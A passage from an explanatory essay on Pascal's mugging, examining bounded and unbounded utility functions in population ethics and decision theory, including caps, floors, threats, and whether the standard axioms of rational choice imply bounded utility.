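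The same is true of average utilitarianism. If no life can be worth more than *W*, however, the average can't exceed *W* either, and the view becomes bounded. Suppose there are the same ten billion people and the best possible life is worth two good ones. A payment of 0.001 lives lowers the average by 10⁻¹³, and adding people, however many and however happy, can't raise it by more than 1. The refusal threshold is therefore 10⁻¹³, the same as for the earlier utility functions with a scale of ten billion lives, because the size of the existing population takes the place of *k*. Promises of extra people with ordinary good lives are worth nothing, since adding them leaves the average unchanged.

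The choice of average also matters. Hurka stresses in *Average Utilitarianisms* (1982) that there are many average theories, some of which average over times as well as people. On a theory that averages welfare per person per year, a billion extra years at the usual level would add nothing to the average. The mugger would then have to promise more intense happiness, and only a cap on welfare per year could limit the value of that promise.

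Sider's own example of a compromise theory, which he calls geometrism, weights people by rank. It lists everyone whose life is worth living from the happiest to the least happy. The first person's welfare counts in full, the second's is divided by a number *r* slightly above 1, the third's by *r*², and so on:

w₁ + w₂/r + w₃/r² + …

People whose lives are worse than nothing form a second list that starts with the most miserable, and the two sums are added. If no life can be worth more than *W*, the value of a population cannot exceed W × r/(r − 1). If *r* is 1.0000000001, this limit is about the value of ten billion of the best possible lives, each counted in full.

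| View | If welfare has no ceiling | If no life can exceed *W* |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | unbounded | unbounded |
| Average utilitarianism | unbounded | at most W |
| Ng's formula with f(n) = √n | unbounded | unbounded |
| Ng's formula with f(n) at most *k* | unbounded | at most k × W |
| Geometrism | unbounded | at most W × r/(r − 1) |

Geometrism is most vulnerable to the mugger's promise to Alice, because making her the happiest person in the world moves her to the top of the list, where her welfare counts in full, while a payment by someone further down the list counts for less.

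### Problems with variable-value views as a source of the cap

Bossert and colleagues prove that a wide class of variable-value views, including Ng's, can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by accepting what Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. This is the claim that it can be better to add people with lives worse than nothing than to add people with lives worth living. Average utilitarianism is the simplest example. In a world of 1,000 people with lives worth 100, adding one person whose life is worth −100 lowers the average to 99.8. Adding 1,000 people with lives worth 1 lowers it to 50.5, so average utilitarianism ranks the second addition as worse.

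The proof assumes that a few unusual lives stop mattering once the rest of the population is large enough. Geometrism violates this assumption because the happiest person always counts in full, however many others there are. This is how it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, and also why it is so vulnerable to the promise to Alice. Sider doesn't advocate the theory. He says that, among other problems, it gives "rather extreme results" about distributive justice, presumably because a unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who is already happier.

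In *What should we do about future generations?*, Ng (1989) accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and recommends total utilitarianism for impartial comparisons. He reserves his dampened formula for cases in which our own interests are affected and we may choose to be partial. Pascal's case qualifies because he would lose his wallet. But the formula would then limit only how much he must sacrifice for others, not how much good the mugger could do.

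Variable-value views may also set the cap too high to be useful. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) adjusted two leading views to fit plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well off they are. They also required the views to satisfy a very weak version of the principle that adding lives worth living doesn't make the world worse. Both views turned out nearly the same as total utilitarianism.

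This can happen in Ng's formula with the exponential dampening function used above. Adding a person whose welfare is only 1% of the average lowers the average slightly and raises f(n) slightly. The addition is an improvement only if *k* is at least about 50 times the existing population, or at least five trillion if 100 billion people have ever lived. With *k* at five trillion, if the wallet is worth 0.001 lives and the mugger promises people at the present average, the refusal threshold is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. That is only twice the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger, so he would hand his wallet to a stranger he found three times as credible.

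### Capping only the utility used for risky choices

Kosonen examines a way to cap the total without changing how it ranks outcomes, which she calls Bounded Expected Totalism. It combines total utilitarianism with expected utility theory and a bounded utility function. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes, so a world with more total welfare is always better. The bound appears only when the agent compares prospects. She adds up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome, converts each total into utility with a capped function *g*, and averages the results by probability:

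EU = p₁ × g(W₁) + p₂ × g(W₂) + …

W₁ is the total welfare in the first possible outcome, W₂ the total in the second, and so on. The function *g* always rises with total welfare but flattens towards a ceiling and a floor. Since only the total matters, the same ceiling limits the utility of both of the mugger's promises. Making Alice's life as good as ten billion ordinary ones has the same utility as creating ten billion ordinary people.

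The order of the steps matters. Suppose the mugger asks for 0.001 lives and promises 10²⁰ good lives, and Pascal's credence is 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose also that each cap below leaves a single good life at almost its full value. The cap on the total is an exponential function with a scale of ten billion lives.

| Order of the steps | Worth of the offer, in good lives | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cap each life, add up the people, average over outcomes | about 10,000 | pays |
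| Add up the people, cap the total, average over outcomes | 0.000001 | refuses |
| Add up the people, average over outcomes, cap the average | about 10,000 | pays |

Prioritarianism uses the first order, and Bounded Expected Totalism uses the second. Kosonen objects that the third violates one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. A simpler objection is that it doesn't help against the mugger. Because *g* always rises, applying it last can't change which average is higher, so the agent makes the same choices as someone with no cap.

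Bounded Expected Totalism differs from a variable-value view even when nothing is uncertain. A trillion people whose lives are each worth 2% of a good life have twice the total welfare of ten billion people who each have a good life, so a bounded expected totalist thinks the larger population is better. Under Ng's formula with the exponential dampening function, the smaller population is about 32 times as good.

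Under risk, the bounded expected totalist is cautious about large totals. Given a choice between the ten billion good lives for certain and a gamble on the trillion poorer ones, with no one existing if it fails, she would take the gamble only if its chance of success were above about 73%. Someone who maximised expected total welfare would take it at any chance above 50%.

Kosonen leaves the ranking of outcomes alone because a series of impossibility theorems in population ethics points towards total utilitarianism. According to these theorems, every way of escaping the Repugnant Conclusion leads to something even harder to accept, such as the Sadistic Conclusion. Someone persuaded by these theorems can still refuse the mugger.

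But total utilitarianism gives no reason for *g* to flatten, so the cap has to come from an attitude to risk. This attitude applies to the total, so how much a new life adds depends on how many other people there are. It can also lead the agent to reject a gamble that is better for Alice and affects no one else.

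## What if the mugger threatens harm instead of promising good?

Yudkowsky's stranger makes a threat, and an upper bound on utility gives no protection against threats. Suppose a mugger tells Pascal that unless he hands over his wallet, a vast number of people will be tortured for the rest of their lives. Suppose also that paying would certainly prevent this. Whether Pascal should pay then depends on how far the torture would push his utility below *v*, its level if he keeps the wallet and the mugger harms nobody.

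If utility has a ceiling but no floor, the mugger can threaten as large a fall in utility as he likes by adding victims. If utility has a floor *L*, the fall can't exceed v − L, and the refusal threshold for a wallet of utility *c* is c/(v − L). Threatening units of disutility instead of victims doesn't help the mugger, because no outcome has a utility below *L*.

### Continuing the curves below zero

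The functions so far covered only good totals. Now let *n* be the number of good lives minus the number of miserable ones, where a miserable life is as bad as a good life is good. The exponential function, 1 − e^(−n/k), needs no change, but the hyperbolic function, n/(k + n), divides by zero at n = −k. Writing it as n/(k + |n|), where |n| is *n* without its sign, solves the problem and makes the curve symmetrical.

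With *k* at ten billion, as before, the two functions give similar values for good totals and very different values for bad ones. The table also shows the plain count n/k, which is unbounded.

| Total | No bounds | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion good lives | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 billion miserable lives | −1 | −1.72 | −0.50 |
| 100 billion miserable lives | −10 | about −22,000 | −0.91 |
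| 1 trillion miserable lives | −100 | −2.7 × 10⁴³ | −0.99 |

The hyperbolic function has a floor of −1. The exponential function has a ceiling but no floor. With the exponential, each further good life adds less than the one before, so in the other direction each further miserable life takes away more.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, explains why this exponential curve can't be given a floor without losing its attraction, which is that a fixed number of lives elsewhere never alters the agent's choices. An agent with this utility function prefers one happy life for certain to a coin toss between none and two. If lives elsewhere make no difference, she must have the same preference when every outcome is worse by a thousand lives, or by a trillion. The curve therefore has to keep bending downwards however far left it goes, so it can't have a floor.

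An expected utility maximiser whose utility function has no lower bound accepts what Russell calls Negative Fanaticism: for any finite loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite loss *y* such that suffering *x* for certain is better than a chance *p* of *y*. Everyday precautions of this kind are sensible. In Russell's example, Kayla has a cough that is almost certainly an allergy, but she skips her mother's birthday in case she gives her grandfather COVID-19. Negative Fanaticism extends this kind of precaution without limit. Russell remarks that the positive and negative versions naturally go together but needn't, and the exponential agent holds only the negative one.

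The next table gives the smallest number of miserable lives a mugger must threaten in order to extract something worth 0.001 good lives from an agent who starts from a total of zero.

| Chance that he carries out the threat | No bounds | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10 trillion | 69 billion | none is enough |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10²⁷ | 391 billion | none is enough |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹⁷ | 2 trillion | none is enough |

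The exponential agent is much easier to threaten than someone whose utility function has no bounds. Each time her credence in the threat falls by a factor of ten, the mugger can compensate by threatening only 23 billion more people.

### Gambling with catastrophe

A floor stops these threats, but it also changes how the agent chooses between disasters. Suppose she has to accept either ten billion miserable lives for certain or a 50% chance of a trillion and otherwise none. Under the hyperbolic function, the certain disaster has a utility of −0.500 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × −0.990 = −0.495. She takes the gamble, although its expected number of miserable lives is 500 billion, fifty times as many.

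Decision theorists call such a choice risk-seeking, since the agent prefers a gamble to a sure outcome that is no worse than the gamble's average. A larger possible disaster would not deter her. She would take a 49% chance of 3^^^^3 miserable lives rather than ten billion for certain, because the gamble can't have an expected utility below −0.49. The second ten billion miserable lives lower her utility by only a third as much as the first ten billion, and later ones hardly lower it at all.

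Any floor on utility has this effect for sufficiently bad outcomes. Suppose that nothing happening has utility zero and that *L* is the lowest level that outcomes can approach. Some disaster *x* must then have a utility below *L*/2. A coin toss between nothing and another disaster, however bad, has an expected utility of at least *L*/2, so the agent prefers the coin toss to the certainty of *x*. The same argument works with a 99.9% chance of the other disaster, for a worse *x*. On the hyperbolic function, the agent prefers a 99.9% chance of 100 trillion miserable lives to the certainty of ten trillion.

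This last preference is an example of what Beckstead and Thomas call negative timidity, which is passing up a deal that would bring much less suffering at a slightly higher probability. They point out that their case against timidity about good things can be adapted to bad ones. Suppose someone faces a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of 10^50,000 miserable lives. She can exchange it for a tenth as many lives at 1.001 times the probability, and can repeat this kind of exchange. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them she has accepted one miserable life for certain in place of a risk that would almost certainly have come to nothing. An agent with a floor stops exchanging at some point, at which she prefers ten times the suffering to a minute increase in its probability. An agent without one never has to stop, provided that ten times the suffering is always more than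 1.001 times as bad.

### Unhappy lives and lollipops

Kosonen presses the objection with a coin toss between small pleasures and enormous harms.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| C | many unhappy lives | one person gets a lollipop |
| D | very many more unhappy lives | two people get lollipops |

If the unhappy lives in C already bring utility close to its floor, the additional ones in D can lower it only slightly. An extra lollipop on tails can then outweigh that loss, in which case the agent chooses D. Kosonen regards this result as ethically untenable.

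The number of unhappy lives needed depends on the curve. Suppose a lollipop is worth a thousandth of a happy day, or about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ on the utility scale used here. Under the hyperbolic function, C must contain about 3 × 10²⁷ lives before the second lollipop outweighs any number of additional lives. If the exponential curve is flipped to give it a floor of −1, about 400 billion are enough. If utility falls in a straight line to a floor at ten billion miserable lives, ten billion are enough, and the agent would create any number beyond that on heads to get a lollipop on tails. Someone who keeps a floor therefore has reason to prefer one that utility approaches slowly, although this does not remove the risk-seeking between ten billion and a trillion lives.

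### Is a floor harder to believe in than a ceiling?

Beckstead and Thomas think that negative timidity is, if anything, worse than positive timidity. As mentioned earlier, they doubt that additional years of a bad life become any less bad. They also object to the attitude to risk it produces. When a ceiling makes an agent refuse good bets, she is at least exaggerating a caution that most people have to some degree. A floor makes her reckless about disasters, which they find "especially implausible". This objection about risk also applies to people who accept that suffering adds up without limit and put the floor only in the utility function they use for gambles. Such a person would have to say that a trillion miserable lives are a hundred times as bad as ten billion, and still choose an even chance of the trillion over the certainty of ten billion.

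The arguments for a lower bound on utility mostly concern the structure of rational choice and don't claim that suffering stops mattering. Kosonen notes that the continuity axiom of expected utility theory supports a lower bound just as it supports an upper one. Continuity implies that any prospect, however bad, is worth risking for a fixed gain once its probability is low enough. Without a lower bound, a gamble on ever larger disasters can have an expected utility of minus infinity, and no probability above zero is low enough to make that gamble worth risking.

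Russell finds further support in a principle called Positive Reflection. According to this principle, a prospect that is at least as good as another given every possible answer to some question is also at least as good before anyone knows the answer. Together with other standard axioms, the principle gives reason to adopt a utility function that is bounded both above and below. Russell thinks the principle has much in its favour but does not endorse it, because its consequences are also very strange.

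A more intuitive case for a floor involves a single person. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether a woman suffers 3^^^^3 years of torture. Before the toss, she can agree to some minor discomfort if the coin spares her, in return for 50 years off the sentence if it doesn't, and she can make this bargain as often as she likes. If every 50 years of torture counts equally, she should keep accepting until the life she would lead if spared is uncomfortable from beginning to end. With a floor, she can decline, since all these bargains together would remove only a negligible fraction of the sentence.

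This is the lollipop case in another form, with a small comfort on one side of the coin and a great deal of suffering on the other. Anyone who thinks the woman may decline has to explain why the agent shouldn't choose option D. One possible answer is that the unhappy lives in D belong to different people, each of whom has a whole life to endure, whereas the extra years of torture fall on someone whose fate is already about as bad as it could be. That answer supports a floor on how bad a single life can be, but not a floor on the badness of a population, which is needed against a mugger who threatens to torture vast numbers of people. Even for one life, accepting a minor discomfort for 50 fewer years of torture, at even odds, seems worthwhile every time the choice comes up.

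### A ceiling without a floor

Someone who finds an upper bound on utility plausible but a lower bound appalling may want to keep only the upper bound. She would then turn down the mugger's bribes but give in to his threats, and the mugger chooses which to offer. If a promise to help orphans fails, he can threaten to torture them. He may not even need a threat. He can say that the orphans are already suffering, in numbers large enough to bring the total value far below zero, and offer to relieve them. Without a lower bound, the value of that offer has no limit, so he can still get her money.

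Population ethics supplies a separate objection. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek reconstruct Parfit's thinking about views on which extra good lives add less and less value. Parfit held that the badness of adding a wretched life should never diminish. But if the value of extra good lives diminishes as more people are alive at one time, and the badness of wretched lives doesn't, this leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. For example, nearly everyone in an enormous population might have an excellent life, while one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. The outcome would be very bad if all these people lived in a single century, but very good if they were spread over ten billion centuries.

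Applying the cap to all good lives, whenever and wherever they occur, removes the odd difference between space and time. But Beard and Kaczmarek argue that it leads to a no less absurd conclusion, that a very good population can become very bad when more groups exactly like it are added. Suppose that the combined value of good lives can't exceed that of ten billion, while each miserable life always subtracts as much as one good life adds below the cap. One planet with ten billion people, of whom one is miserable, is well worth having. Ten billion such planets contain ten billion miserable people, whose suffering cancels the maximum value of the good lives. Twenty billion such planets are worse than an empty universe, although life on each is as good as on the first.

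Parfit's solution was to remove the upper limit on the value of good lives. *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view* (2001) argues that his objection to one theory with such a limit fails, but offers a broader objection that it takes to defeat the theory anyway. Adding a matching lower limit for miserable lives would only partly solve the problem. The value of twenty billion planets would no longer be negative, but total value would still sink towards zero as the planets multiplied, because the sums for good and miserable lives would both approach their limits.

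The exponential function avoids this problem because it applies to the net total, and each extra planet raises that total. Its defects appear only under risk, but they are severe. Its ceiling is 1, so on a fair coin toss no amount of good on heads can make up for more than about 6.9 billion miserable lives on tails. The agent would also accept ten billion miserable lives for certain to avoid a one-in-10⁴³ chance of a trillion. A gentler hybrid, bounded for positive totals and linear for negative ones, treats each miserable life as equally bad, but it leaves the agent as vulnerable to a mugger's threats as someone with an unbounded utility function.

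The floor doesn't have to be as close to zero as the ceiling. Suppose an agent keeps the hyperbolic function for good totals and uses n/(k + |n|/100) for bad ones, which has the same slope at zero but a floor of −100. If the money the mugger demands is worth 0.001 lives to her, she refuses when her credence in the threat is below 10⁻¹⁵, so at 10⁻¹⁶ she still keeps her money. She chooses ten billion miserable lives for certain over an even chance of a trillion, as most people would want her to. She begins to gamble only with disasters about a hundred times larger, where she prefers an even chance of 100 trillion miserable lives to a trillion for certain. The lower floor also means that she won't run more than about a 1% risk of the worst disasters for any amount of good, compared with 50% under the symmetrical function.

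## Do the axioms of rational choice already require bounded utility?

Kosonen describes bounded utility as the orthodox view in decision theory, because the usual axioms of rational preference, from which theorists derive expected utility maximisation, also imply that utility is bounded. If so, anyone with an unbounded utility function is already irrational, and a bound needs no defence as a reply to muggers. But whether the axioms imply a bound depends on which gambles they cover.

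### The axioms, and an unbounded agent who satisfies them

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if she were maximising the expected utility of some function. In the usual modern form there are four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y in her eyes, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
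- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance *p* of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z. This holds for any Z and any *p* above zero.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that she prefers a chance *p* of X (otherwise Z) to Y, and prefers Y to a chance *q* of X (otherwise Z).

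Continuity rules out prizes so good that any chance of them is worth taking, and disasters so bad that no risk of them is worth running. Most people's choices fit this even when the disaster is death, since they will cross a road to buy a newspaper.

The second half of Continuity is compatible with fanaticism, which the mugger relies on, so it does not by itself protect Pascal. It guarantees that, for each reward, some chance of it is too small to be worth paying for. Fanaticism is the claim that, for each chance, some reward is large enough to make paying worthwhile. Both can be true because the chance that is too small can differ from reward to reward.

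Take an agent who counts happy days without limit, so that u(n) = n, and who considers only prospects with finitely many outcomes. Every such prospect has a finite expected number of days, and she ranks prospects by that number. Completeness and Transitivity follow because numbers come in order. For Independence, let *x* and *y* be the expected days in X and Y. Mixing each with Z leaves a gap of p(x − y) between them, which is positive whenever *x* is larger than *y*. For Continuity, let *z* be the expected days in Z. A chance *p* of X, and otherwise Z, beats Y exactly when

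p > (y − z)/(x − z)

Since *x* is larger than *y* and *y* is larger than *z*, the fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1, so some probabilities lie above it and some below. If the choice is between one happy day and a chance of 10¹⁸ days, the fraction is 10⁻¹⁸. If the prize is 3^^^^3 days, it is 1/3^^^^3, which is still above zero. Bostrom's offer has only two outcomes, so an agent can accept it, and every larger offer like it, without violating any of the four axioms.

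### Infinitely many prizes

The picture changes once the axioms also cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Kosonen gives a proof adapted from the economist David Kreps.

Suppose that utility has no upper bound, and give the outcome in which nothing happens a utility of 0. Then there is an outcome with a utility of at least 2, another with at least 4, another with at least 8, and so on. Let A be a St Petersburg gamble that yields these outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. Each outcome adds at least 1 to the expected utility of A, so the total is infinite.

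Let B be one happy day for certain, with a utility of 1, and let C be nothing. The agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some probability *q* above zero at which she prefers B to a gamble that gives A with probability *q* and otherwise nothing. But that gamble has infinite expected utility however small *q* is, so she always prefers it to B. So if she satisfies continuity, her utility must be bounded.

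At *q* = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, the first 10¹⁰⁰ prizes are together worth as much as the happy day, and the remaining prizes make the gamble worth more. If A stopped after any finite number of prizes, the agent would prefer the happy day at a small enough *q*. The mugger raises his offer to make up for longer odds, but the complete gamble already contains prizes big enough to make up for any odds. No gamble can do this for an agent with bounded utility. If her ceiling is *M*, then A is worth at most *M*, and she prefers the happy day at any *q* below 1/*M*. A similar argument with ever worse outcomes shows that utility has a floor.

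The proof also assumes that the agent ranks infinite gambles by expected utility, which the four axioms alone don't guarantee. Mathematically, an agent's utility could grow without limit as happy days are added, and she could still assign A a finite value such as 100 and extend her other valuations so that she satisfied all four axioms. A version of A that stopped after 101 prizes has an expected utility of at least 101, so she would prefer it to A, even though A's prize is at least as good however the coin falls. Few people would want to avoid the conclusion this way, but the example shows that the bound comes from Continuity combined with a view about infinite gambles.

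### Savage's system

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, whereas Leonard Savage derives them in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He considers an agent with preferences among acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to the possible states of the world. He derives both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from seven postulates about these preferences, known as P1 to P7.

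In *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), Peter Fishburn proved that Savage's postulates require bounded utility, which Savage himself had not proved. The proof depends in particular on P6 and P7. P6 in effect lets the agent divide the possible states as finely as she likes, as though she could always toss another coin. Under P7, which concerns acts with many possible outcomes, one act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every outcome the other might lead to.

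Suppose an agent satisfies the postulates but has an unbounded utility function. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and two acts, G and G′, pay prizes with the following utilities.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Utility of prize under G | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Utility of prize under G′ | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

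G′ pays more than G if the first toss is heads and the same otherwise. G′ is therefore better than G by Savage's sure-thing principle, under which outcomes that two acts share make no difference to the choice between them. But G is also better than any fixed prize, because a version of G that stops after enough tosses is better than that prize. So G is better than each prize that G′ could pay, and by P7 it is at least as good as G′, which contradicts the first result.

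The contradiction depends on several parts of the system. P6 supplies events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, so G does too. But P7 is decisive, because without it the postulates guarantee expected utility maximisation only for acts with finitely many outcomes, where unbounded utility causes no contradiction.

Readers of *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a post on LessWrong, disagreed about what to blame. One reader at first found P7 self-evident and was more suspicious of P6, then had second thoughts about P7 after considering two tickets for a St Petersburg gamble, one costing a dollar and the other two. An agent with unbounded utility prefers the two-dollar ticket to any particular payout from the one-dollar ticket, so P7 ranks the two-dollar ticket at least as high, even though it is the same gamble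 for a dollar more. One can read this as a counterexample either to P7 or to unbounded utility, and the proof doesn't favour either reading. Whether agents with unbounded utility run into sure losses bears on which reading is right.

### Menger, Aumann and the value of gambles

Menger pointed out in 1934, before either set of axioms, that any unbounded utility function allows a St Petersburg gamble with infinite expected utility. Deriving a bound from this requires a judgment about gambles rather than an axiom, namely that no gamble which almost always pays a modest prize is worth giving up everything one has.

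Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, disputes the use of such gambles. He argues that no rational person would believe that the prizes will be paid, so the gamble reveals nothing absurd even in valuing money at its face amount. This is a reasonable reply to a casino, but it is less effective as a defence of unbounded utility, because the expected payoff stays infinite if the agent gives any probability above zero to being paid. For the reply to work, an agent with unbounded utility has to be completely certain that the casino won't pay.

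A later paper by Shapley (1976), *Lotteries and Menus*, separates two questions that Menger's argument runs together: whether utility is bounded and whether it is linear in money. Shapley argues that the gamble can be changed so that utilities are bounded and a linear utility for money still looks absurd. Suppose the game ends after 1,000 tosses, so that its largest prize is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ dollars. An agent who values money at face value up to that amount and nothing beyond it has a bounded utility function. She would still pay nearly 1,000 dollars for a ticket with a 15/16 chance of returning 16 dollars or less. If that price is absurd, it is because her utility flattens too slowly, and a bound alone doesn't correct that.

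Shapley also argues that the logical difficulty with unbounded utility doesn't need a lottery. He illustrates this with a game called Blank Check, in which a player who may write any sum on a cheque, and always prefers a larger one, has no best choice. A ceiling on utility doesn't entirely remove this difficulty, because a larger sum is still always better if utility keeps rising towards the ceiling. But a bounded agent, unlike an unbounded one, can write a sum that leaves almost no utility to be gained.

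Robert Aumann argued for bounded utility from a different judgment in a comment, *The St. Petersburg paradox* (1977). The computer scientist Daniel Lehmann summarises the argument in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. If utility is unbounded, then for any probability, however small, some outcome is so good that an agent would give up a long and happy life for that chance of it, even if losing the gamble led to a much worse outcome. For example, if immediate death has a utility of 0 and the long and happy life has a utility of 1, the agent should accept almost certain death for a one in 10³⁰ chance of any prize with a utility above 10³⁰. Aumann found this very unreasonable.

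The argument is forceful because it concerns a single choice that anyone can imagine making, but it is narrower than it looks. Someone could agree with Aumann because she thinks nothing that could happen to her would be 10³⁰ times as good as a long and happy life. That would limit the utility of her own life but not the value of helping other people.

Lehmann accepts the argument against unbounded utility but points out that it doesn't rule out infinite utility. Suppose that a long and happy life has infinite utility and that nothing is better. Then no prize would give the agent a reason to gamble such a life away. This agent satisfies Aumann, but a different mugger can easily exploit her if she doesn't already have the long and happy life. She will give up anything of finite utility for any chance of it, so the mugger doesn't have to name a large number.

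### Restricting the gambles

The theorems depend on gambles like A and G, so the simplest way to avoid their conclusion is to exclude such gambles. Limiting the axioms to gambles with finitely many outcomes does this, but it also excludes gambles that an agent with unbounded utility should be able to rank. For example, a gamble that gives *n* happy days with probability 1/2ⁿ has infinitely many outcomes and no largest prize, yet its expected value is just two days.

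Several writers have therefore looked for axioms that allow infinite gambles only if their expected utility is finite. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives axioms that cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes without necessarily implying that utility is bounded. Peter Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) does the same for a family of theories, including Savage's and von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Wakker relies on a condition called truncation-continuity, which roughly ties the value of a gamble to the values of versions of it whose most extreme outcomes have been cut off. The resulting theory can handle, for example, the normal distribution, which has no largest or smallest value but has a finite average.

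*Utility need not be bounded*, a LessWrong post, argues from a similar revision of Savage's axioms that we should not infer a bound from the theorem. It draws a comparison with calculus, where mathematicians accept that some functions have no integral over the whole number line instead of concluding that the numbers must stop somewhere. Similarly, the post allows St Petersburg gambles only as "second-class citizens" and excludes wilder infinite games. It also notes that Savage did not know at first that his axioms implied a bound, so the bound can't have been one of his reasons for choosing them.

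One commenter objected that this is like claiming to have solved a famous impossibility theorem about voting by declaring the awkward elections out of scope. Some people do give a small probability to being offered a St Petersburg gamble, and they have preferences about what to do then. The author replied that the revised axioms exclude less than Savage's, since every agent who satisfies his also satisfies the new ones. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about the gambles the axioms leave out. A bounded agent can assign a finite value to any describable gamble, including the St Petersburg gamble with orphans as prizes that a mugger might offer Pascal. An unbounded agent under the revised axioms either gives that gamble infinite value or gets no guidance about it. The author gives such offers essentially no credence and treats them as outside the scope of utility theory.

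A related escape changes what the agent has preferences about. In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the available gambles come from the agent's picture of the world, and nobody can create new ones by attaching prizes to coin tosses. According to the same post, every prospect in this theory must have finite utility, but utilities need not be bounded. One axiom requires that if a prospect has two possible outcomes, one better than the other, its value lies strictly between theirs. If the better outcome had infinite utility, the uncertain prospect would be just as good, which would violate the axiom.

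### Beliefs that already contain such gambles

These escapes work only if an agent can leave gambles with infinite expected utility out of its deliberations. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2009) describes an agent that cannot do this. The agent interacts repeatedly with an unknown environment, and its hypotheses about that environment include every function a computer could calculate. Given some further assumptions, de Blanc proved that if the agent's utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of any policy is undefined.

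A simplified version of the argument needs two assumptions. First, the agent gives every program that might be generating its environment at least some positive probability that can be calculated from the program's text, such as 1/2 raised to the power of its length. Second, the utility function is computable and has no upper bound. A program can then read its own text, calculate the minimum probability *q* that the agent must give it, search for an outcome with a utility above 1/*q*, and produce that outcome. This hypothesis adds more than 1 to the expected utility of whatever the agent does. A program 1,000 bits long needs an outcome with a utility above about 10³⁰¹, which is easy to specify if utility is unbounded. Adding idle lines to the program creates infinitely many others that each add more than 1, so the sum never settles on a finite value. If utility has no lower bound either,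 other programs contribute amounts below −1, and the sum is undefined.

The result makes precise Yudkowsky's worry that a short program can describe an enormous stake. It also undercuts the idea of excluding certain gambles, because every option open to this agent, including doing nothing, is one of those gambles.

It does not prove that unbounded utility is irrational, since someone could reject the assumptions about belief. The second assumption is the most questionable. The sum can converge if the agent penalises a hypothesis for complexity and also makes it less probable in proportion to the size of its payoff, as Hanson's and Baumann's replies to the mugger suggest. The agent must then hold that a hypothesis is less likely to be true simply because more would be at stake if it were.

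### Giving up Continuity

An agent with unbounded utility could instead accept infinite gambles and drop Continuity. Any chance of a St Petersburg gamble, however small, would then be better than any finite good. Defenders of the axiom argue that a clever trader can lead such an agent into a sure loss, but she has a more immediate problem. Suppose she thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance that a stranger will deliver such a gamble if she pays him. Paying one livre and paying everything she owns both have infinite expected utility, so she has no reason on that basis to prefer paying less. If she thinks there is any chance that he will deliver it unpaid, refusing has infinite expected utility too.

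Lehmann's theory can still rank some of these options. It uses an extended number system containing infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, and counts one utility as greater than another only if the difference is not negligible relative to the greater one. A 50% chance of an infinite prize therefore beats a 40% chance of it. But finite differences are negligible compared with the prize, so Independence has to be weakened as well. Lehmann thinks this is sometimes reasonable. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket for a holiday in Hawaii might not care whether the losers get a free magazine.

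Lehmann's main example against Continuity is a patient who will die within weeks without an operation that will either give her a long and happy life or kill her on the table. He accepts that a patient could reasonably refuse if the odds were bad enough, but he denies that it is irrational to prefer the operation at every chance of success above zero. It is easy to sympathise with this preference because she has only a few weeks to lose. But the same preferences would commit her to giving up anything of finite value for the slightest improvement in her chances, which is the behaviour that bounding utility was supposed to prevent.

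### A bound of any height will do

The proof from Kreps shows that anyone who accepts Continuity and ranks every infinite gamble by its expected utility must have a bounded utility function. It doesn't show how high the bound is. The axioms allow a function that flattens at around ten billion lives or one that flattens at around 3^^^3.

The axioms also cannot rule out any particular payment to a mugger. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility makes any finite list of choices between gambles with finitely many outcomes. An agent with bounded utility could make all the same choices if her utility function matched the first agent's up to the largest prize on the list and flattened only after that.

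For Bostrom's Pascal, utility could therefore equal the number of happy days up to 10¹⁸, then level off towards a ceiling of 2 × 10¹⁸. He would satisfy every axiom, even for infinite gambles, and still hand over his wallet.

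## Does unbounded utility lead to contradictions or sure losses?

Each theorem that requires utility to be bounded rests on an axiom, such as Continuity or Savage's P7, that an agent with unbounded utility could drop. Other arguments try to show that dropping such an axiom leaves her with preferences nobody could want. In some, she ranks a gamble above itself, and in others she pays for something she could have had for free. Nearly all of these arguments involve the St Petersburg gamble.

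### A gamble better than anything it can pay

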